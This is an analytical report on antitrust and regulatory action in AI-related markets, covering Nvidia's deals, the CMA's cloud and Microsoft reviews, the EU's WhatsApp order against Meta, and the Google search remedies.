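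Nvidia has reasons to keep its promise. Open models create demand for chips, most of which Nvidia hopes to sell, and developers could copy their models to another site if the platform got worse. But they would be slow to move, because the platform's main attraction is that so many others already use it.

American enforcers have rejected a similar assurance from Nvidia before. When it tried to buy Arm for $40 billion, it said it would keep licensing Arm's designs to Nvidia's competitors. In December 2021 the FTC sued to block the purchase, and Nvidia abandoned the deal two months later. Arm's designs were much harder to replace than a website for sharing models, so the precedent is useful but not decisive.

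### Run:ai and the EU's problem with small targets

It is not clear that anyone in Europe can review the Hugging Face deal. The main EU test requires at least two of the merging companies to have an EU turnover above €250 million each. Hugging Face's annual revenue is only about $150 million, according to Bologa. Nvidia is paying roughly 86 times that, which suggests that it values the company far more for its position in the industry than for its current sales.

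The same problem arose when Nvidia bought Run:ai, an Israeli start-up whose software shares out a pool of AI chips among many computing jobs. Verdict, a business news site, puts the price at $700 million. *Catch me if you can*, by the law firm Weil, explains that Run:ai's sales were below both the EU and the Italian thresholds. But Italian law lets the competition authority call in some deals below the national thresholds. The authority called in this one and referred it to the Commission, which cleared the purchase without conditions. It was the first such referral the Commission had accepted since the Illumina judgment.

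Nvidia sued on 10 January 2025, although it had already won clearance to buy Run:ai. A victory would do little for that deal but could keep the Commission from reviewing later purchases. According to Verdict, Nvidia complains that Italy relied on "loosely defined, ex post, discretionary call-in powers", so companies could not tell beforehand whether their deals were subject to review.

That argument has some force. The Court of Justice stressed legal certainty in *Illumina*, and Norton Rose Fulbright's *Nvidia/Run:AI referral* points out that companies cannot know "quickly and easily" whether an authority will call in a small deal. But Italy's power comes from a national statute, which is what *Illumina* seemed to require. A fixed threshold gives companies more certainty, but it also lets them work out which deals will escape review.

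The case is before the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, which is due to rule on 16 December 2026. Boyce (2026) reports in *Nvidia quizzed by EU judges on why it didn’t appeal Italian call-in* that judges at a hearing in March asked why Nvidia had not challenged the call-in in Italy's courts. If the judges decide that it should have, they could reject the case without saying much about call-in powers in general.

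If the Commission wins, a member state with such a power could call in the Hugging Face purchase and refer it to Brussels. If Nvidia wins on its main argument, the Commission would probably depend on referrals from states whose ordinary merger rules cover the deal. Germany and Austria might be able to refer it, because their tests consider a deal's price as well as turnover, provided the target does enough business there. The losing side can appeal to the Court of Justice, so the law may still be unsettled when Nvidia plans to close the purchase.

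European regulators are already scrutinising Nvidia's promise of openness, according to Bologa, and ten civil society organisations have asked competition authorities to investigate. The organisations argue that Europe could become dependent on one company's chips even if it stops depending on a few companies' models.

### The CMA's cloud investigation

The CMA has carried out a market investigation into cloud computing, which let it examine the whole market without accusing any company of breaking the law. On 31 July 2025, the independent group that ran the investigation decided that competition was not working well. UK customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024. As an illustration, the group calculated that prices 5% above the competitive level would cost them about £500 million a year.

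Microsoft and AWS had earned returns well above their cost of capital for years, and the cost of building data centres made it hard for others to compete with them. Fewer than 1% of customers switched provider each year. The CMA attributed this partly to egress fees, which providers charge for moving data out of their clouds, and partly to technical differences that make one provider's services hard to replace with another's. These obstacles also discouraged customers from using several clouds at once.

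The remaining problem was Microsoft's licensing. Many businesses depend on Microsoft products such as Windows Server and the database SQL Server, and AWS and Google need licences to offer them on their own clouds. Microsoft charged AWS and Google more for some of these products than it charged some of its own cloud customers. This is a clear example of a supplier using an input against competitors, although the input was ordinary business software, not specific to AI.

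The investigation found that two practices critics had blamed were not harming competition. Discounts for customers who commit to a level of spending did no harm in their current form, because rival providers could profitably compete for those customers. Free cloud credits did no harm either, though they might if they grew.

The group also did not find that AI had yet changed competition in cloud services much, though it expected AI to matter more over time. Only a few customers, mainly model developers, rented infrastructure built around AI chips. The decision is therefore strong evidence that ordinary cloud customers have too little choice, but much weaker evidence about whether AI developers can get the computing they need.

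The group recommended that the CMA's board give priority to investigating whether Microsoft and AWS should have strategic market status (SMS) in cloud services, although it could have imposed remedies itself. An SMS designation lets the CMA impose conduct rules on a firm with entrenched power in a digital activity, and adjust them as the market changes. The group called its recommendation the only effective remedy that could deal with all the problems it had found.

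The board did not follow the recommendation. It accepted voluntary steps from both companies instead, as set out in the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), published on 31 March. The companies agreed to drop egress fees for UK customers who switch, for at least 180 days, and to lower the fees for customers who use several clouds. They also agreed to connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's, and to give customers and competitors a clear way to request technical information.

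The CMA's board saw no material progress on Microsoft's licensing, so it decided to open a strategic market status (SMS) investigation into the company's business software instead. The investigation began on 14 May, and the CMA proposed a designation in October.

Kip Meek, who had chaired the cloud investigation, called the board's decision "perfectly sensible and pragmatic" in The Stack's *AWS, Azure offer data egress sweeteners at the point of a sword*. In the same article, Simon Hansford of Civo, a smaller cloud provider, warned that voluntary commitments are hard to enforce. Macfarlanes, in *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions*, called the decision a surprise and asked whether the CMA is making too little use of its new powers.

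Speed is the best argument for the board's choice. An SMS investigation normally takes up to nine months, and conduct rules come only after that, whereas the companies could cut fees at once. But the CMA cannot fine AWS for breaking a voluntary promise. It can only threaten to open the investigation it postponed, and that threat becomes less credible each time the CMA finds the companies' progress insufficient and does not open one.

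The CMA's first review came on 16 October. According to Stanciuc's *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more to ease cloud* (2026), the two companies had reduced switching fees but could do more about the remaining barriers. The CMA did not impose any rules on their cloud services. On 19 November it asked for evidence about identity and access management, the systems that control who can use what in a cloud, and Kubernetes, open-source software for running applications across many machines (CMA, *Business software and cloud services*, 2026). Both affect how much work it takes to move an application, which lower fees do not change.

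### Cloud rules in the EU

The EU's Data Act already requires cloud providers to help customers switch and, from 12 January 2027, generally bans charging them for it. AWS and Microsoft will have to comply in the EU, while their similar promises in the UK remain voluntary.

On 18 November 2025 the Commission also opened two investigations into whether AWS and Microsoft's Azure should count as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act, even though neither met the act's usual size thresholds for cloud services. It aimed to finish both in about a year. Opening the investigations was not a finding against either company, but designation would impose binding obligations on how they treat business customers and rivals. A third investigation, with a longer timetable, concerns whether the act's obligations, which legislators wrote largely for consumer platforms, suit cloud computing.

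## Incumbents extending their power into AI products

The entrenchment risk in the joint statement is easier to see in consumer platforms than in cloud computing. A company that already runs the search engine, messaging service, phone system or office software people use every day can put its own AI product in front of them at little cost. A rival with an equally good product has to persuade people to seek it out.

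One way incumbents can use this advantage is to pay for default placement, because many people keep whatever comes with their phone. Google paid $26.3 billion in 2021 for default placement of its search engine, and an American court found that about half of US searches went through defaults covered by its contracts. In 2025 a Google executive testified that the company was also paying Samsung to preinstall its Gemini assistant. Such a deal conflicts with the principle of choice most clearly if it also stops the phone maker from installing a rival product.

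Bundling is mainly a fair dealing problem. If an office subscription already includes an AI assistant, a customer who prefers another company's assistant has to pay for both. In January 2025 Microsoft added its Copilot assistant to its consumer Microsoft 365 plans in most countries and raised their prices. Bundles can also save customers money and trouble, so an authority has to show that a particular bundle shuts out rivals.

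A platform owner can also limit interoperability by refusing to let rival assistants connect to its platform. An assistant is much more useful if it can work where the user's messages, documents and apps already are.

The last practice is Google's use of publishers' articles in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that its search engine now puts above many results. A reader who gets the answer from the summary may never visit the publisher's site. A publisher could keep its articles out of the summaries by blocking Google's search crawler, but it would also disappear from search, and few could do without search traffic. This is a fair dealing problem, and it resembles the buyer power that the signatories worried about. It may also hurt rival AI developers, who have to pay for content that Google gets free.

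### The WhatsApp case

The European Commission's case against Meta, which owns WhatsApp, is the clearest test so far of the interoperability principle. Companies use the WhatsApp for Business API to connect their systems to the app and chat with customers. AI developers used it to offer general-purpose assistants, including ChatGPT, Perplexity and smaller services such as Luzia and Poke (Ribera, 2026, *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*).

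On 15 October 2025 Meta announced terms that banned general-purpose AI assistants from WhatsApp's business interface. Businesses could still use AI to answer their own customers. When the ban took full effect on 15 January 2026, Meta AI was the only general-purpose assistant left on WhatsApp.

The Commission opened an investigation in December 2025. On 9 February it sent Meta a statement of objections, which formally set out its case, and said it intended to impose interim measures, which are temporary binding orders made during an antitrust investigation. Meta let rival AI chatbots back onto WhatsApp on 4 March, for a fee. The Commission objected again in April, and in May Meta offered a month of free access, according to Hancock's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*.

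On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days, on the terms that had applied before October. The order lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029, whichever comes first. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover and add daily penalties.

The legal test, set out in the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), requires an infringement "at first sight" and an urgent need to prevent serious and irreparable harm to competition. On infringement, the Commission found that Meta had probably dominated consumer messaging in Europe since at least January 2023 and had probably abused this position by shutting rivals out. It treated the March fee as equivalent to a ban. On urgency, it argued that small companies could still challenge large ones in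 the market for AI assistants, and that a final decision might come too late to help them.

Meta had previously let rival AI assistants use WhatsApp, and this mattered. EU law rarely makes a dominant company share something it has always kept to itself, and generally does so only if competitors cannot do without it. The law firm Steptoe's *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants* explains that abuse is easier to prove when a company withdraws access it has already given. Steptoe still expects the final decision to depend partly on whether rival assistants need WhatsApp.

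Meta said publicly that the Commission had let "OpenAI and some of the largest companies in the world" use a paid product for free, at the expense of the European businesses that pay for it, according to Chan (2026), in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*. It also told the Commission that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified the ban and that the fee had restored real access. The Commission rejected all three arguments in its full decision, published on 20 October, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

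The complaint about payment is weaker than it sounds, because Meta had chosen to give AI companies free access. The size of the fee is harder to judge. Ribera said rivals could not sustain it but gave no figures when she announced the order. A charge on each message is harder for a free assistant to absorb than for a bank that handles only the occasional customer message, because the assistant may answer one person dozens of times a day.

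Meta's best argument is that rivals do not need WhatsApp. OpenAI built a huge audience through its own app and website, so losing WhatsApp is unlikely to drive it out of the market. But a start-up that reaches most of its users through messaging apps could lose its business. So the order makes most sense as protection for small assistants, even though it gives OpenAI the same free access.

Meta appealed to the General Court in August, according to Slaughter and May, the law firm advising it. An appeal does not automatically suspend an order, but the court can suspend one if a company asks, as it did in 2001 after the Commission imposed interim measures on the data company IMS Health. Steptoe says that the court found the legal case seriously open to doubt and the harm reversible, and that the Commission later withdrew the measures. Between that case and the Meta order, the Commission imposed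 interim measures only once, on the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019.

Even the Commission's urgent order came almost five months after the ban took full effect. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright's *Global convergence on the use of interim measures in competition law* ranks the Commission third, behind the competition authorities of Italy, which acted in December 2025, and Brazil, which acted in January 2026.

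Although Meta is a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act, the Commission had to use ordinary antitrust law because the act did not cover the case. The act requires WhatsApp to open up to rival messaging services, but Steptoe points out that this duty does not extend to AI assistants that want to use WhatsApp's business interface.

### Microsoft's office software and Copilot

On 16 October 2026 the CMA proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status in business software. The proposal covers PC operating systems, office suites, security software, server operating systems and databases. More than a million British businesses and public bodies use these products, according to *UK regulator proposes new oversight of Microsoft business software* (Salvador, 2026).

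The CMA's main reason is that customers find it hard to leave. Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft's business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator*, reports that the CMA blames both Microsoft's commercial practices and the way its products work together, which encourages customers to take more Microsoft products and puts other developers at a disadvantage. A company that replaces its office suite may also have to retrain staff, move its files and rebuild connections to its security software.

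Copilot could benefit from all of this. It can draw on a worker's emails, documents and meetings because Microsoft makes the software that holds them. A rival assistant needs Microsoft's permission and a good technical connection to do the same, and it has to compete with the price of Microsoft's bundle. The CMA plans to investigate further whether customers can freely choose AI tools and whether Copilot's rivals can compete on equal terms. It has not yet concluded that they cannot. Microsoft says its products, including Copilot, are interoperable and customers can use them alongside competing services.

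Microsoft's critics supported the investigation from the start. Adshead (2026), in *Overwhelming support for Microsoft SMS designation in CMA responses*, counted 25 organisations in favour of designation. One of them, the Open Cloud Coalition, estimated that the problem costs the British public sector £60 million a year. The coalition's members include Google, which competes with Microsoft in office software and cloud computing, so the estimate needs independent checking.

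The consultation closed on 13 November, and the CMA has to make its final decision by 13 February 2027, according to the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026). Designation would let the CMA impose conduct requirements, such as one that Microsoft give rival assistants the same access to documents that Copilot has. The CMA would first have to consult on each requirement and show that it was proportionate. Designation would also automatically require Microsoft to tell the CMA about certain large share purchases, which could include stakes in AI developers, before completing them. It would not mean that Microsoft had broken the law, and it would not change any customer's contract.

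The FTC is investigating some of the same conduct. According to press reports, it began a broad investigation of Microsoft in late 2024, covering cloud computing, software licensing, security products and AI. The investigation began under Khan and continued under Ferguson. By February 2026 the FTC was reportedly asking Microsoft's competitors about its licensing and how it bundles AI and security features with Windows and Office.

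### Google's search engine and phones

In October 2025, the CMA gave Google's search engine strategic market status in the UK. It included AI Overviews and AI Mode, a conversational version of search, because they are part of the search service. It left out the separate Gemini assistant but said it would keep that choice under review. The boundary is awkward because a person can ask AI Mode and Gemini the same question, but the designation covers only AI Mode's answer.

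In January 2026 the CMA proposed a conduct requirement that would let publishers keep their content out of AI Overviews without dropping out of ordinary search results. Publishers could then refuse Google's terms without the threat of losing their place in search. But the requirement would not oblige Google to pay anyone, and if only one newspaper opted out, Google might summarise a competitor's article instead.

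The Commission opened an antitrust investigation into the same practice in December 2025. It is also looking at YouTube, which requires creators to let Google use their videos, including for AI training, but bars rival developers from training on them. If the Commission proves its case, it can fine Google and order it to change its terms. Google said the complaint behind the investigation risked stifling innovation.

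In January 2026 the Commission also started two proceedings under the Digital Markets Act to specify how Google must comply with existing duties, without accusing it of a breach. One concerns rival assistants' access to the Android features that Gemini uses. The other concerns the search data that Google must share with competing search engines, and whether chatbot providers qualify to receive it. The Commission planned to finish both within six months. Search data could help a chatbot find current information, but sharing it puts privacy at risk because searches can identify people even without their names.

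The American search case against Google has produced remedies that cover AI products. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search. A year later he barred it from exclusive distribution contracts for its search engine or Gemini, and ordered it to share some search data with qualified competitors, which may include AI companies. He let Google keep paying for default placement and refused to make it sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI companies had become a new source of competition. Google appealed in January 2026, and the government cross-appealed the next month.

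The joint statement had little influence on several of these cases. The US search case began almost four years earlier, and the UK and EU had both passed their digital markets laws before July 2024.

| Case | Began | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| US v Google (search) | October 2020 | US monopolisation law |
| FTC and Microsoft | Late 2024 | US antitrust and FTC law |
| CMA and Google search | January 2025 | Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act |
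| Commission and WhatsApp | December 2025 | EU law on abuse of dominance |
| Commission and publishers' content | December 2025 | EU law on abuse of dominance |
| Commission, Android and search data | January 2026 | Digital Markets Act |
| CMA and Microsoft software | May 2026 | Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act |

### Have the incumbents become entrenched?

The growth of OpenAI and Anthropic is the best evidence that incumbents have not extended their power into AI products. Neither company had a search engine, a phone operating system or an office suite to build on. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

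The models themselves are also hard to monopolise. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best downloadable model was about three months behind the best public closed models in early December. A business that dislikes a closed model's price can therefore run a downloadable model that is slightly behind it, or rent one from another supplier. But a downloadable model does not come with users or with access to WhatsApp or Android.

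Incumbents have the advantage in reaching people. Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in October 2026, up from 650 million a year earlier, according to PPC Land's report of Alphabet's announcement. Some of that growth must come from Google's hold on phones and search, but Gemini has also become a better product, and the user count doesn't show how much each contributed. Monthly users are also a looser measure than the weekly users OpenAI reports, because they include people who open the app once a month, who would be missed by a weekly count in most weeks.

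Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have stakes in Anthropic, so these incumbents still profit when the newcomers take business from them.

The prediction that incumbents would keep out newcomers has proved wrong for the two largest, but it remains plausible for makers of smaller assistants, which cannot spend billions on building their own audiences. OpenAI's growth is also imperfect evidence of what happens when platforms exclude rivals, because most of it came before Meta shut rivals out of WhatsApp.

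### Acting early and the cost of mistakes

Ribera argues for acting early because a market can tip before an authority finishes its case, which is also the reasoning behind the joint statement. Meta would lose some fees and computing capacity for up to three years if an order against it proved mistaken, but wrongly refusing to act could close down companies that a later judgment would not bring back. That difference favours the order even if the Commission is far from certain to win in the end.

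The argument against requiring equal access is that assistants often work well because they are integrated with other services. An assistant that can read a calendar, find the relevant email and book the train needs deep access to all three, and a company can build that faster and more safely for its own product than for every competitor's. If the law requires equal access from the first day, the company may delay the feature. Agence Europe's *Meta has five days to restore free access to its WhatsApp platform* reports that Apple blamed EU rules for holding up its new AI version of Siri in Europe, an accusation the Commission rejected. Apple has an obvious interest in blaming the rules, but the drawback it describes is real.

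The WhatsApp order could also discourage some companies from opening their platforms, if doing so means they may have to keep them open and opponents must meet a harder legal test to force open a platform that has always been closed.

Both objections are weaker against the WhatsApp order than against broader access rules. Meta only had to restore an interface it had already built, and it could keep improving Meta AI. Giving rivals the access that Gemini has to Android, or that Copilot has to office documents, requires new engineering and creates new ways for data to leak. An authority that orders such access needs stronger evidence that rivals cannot compete without it.
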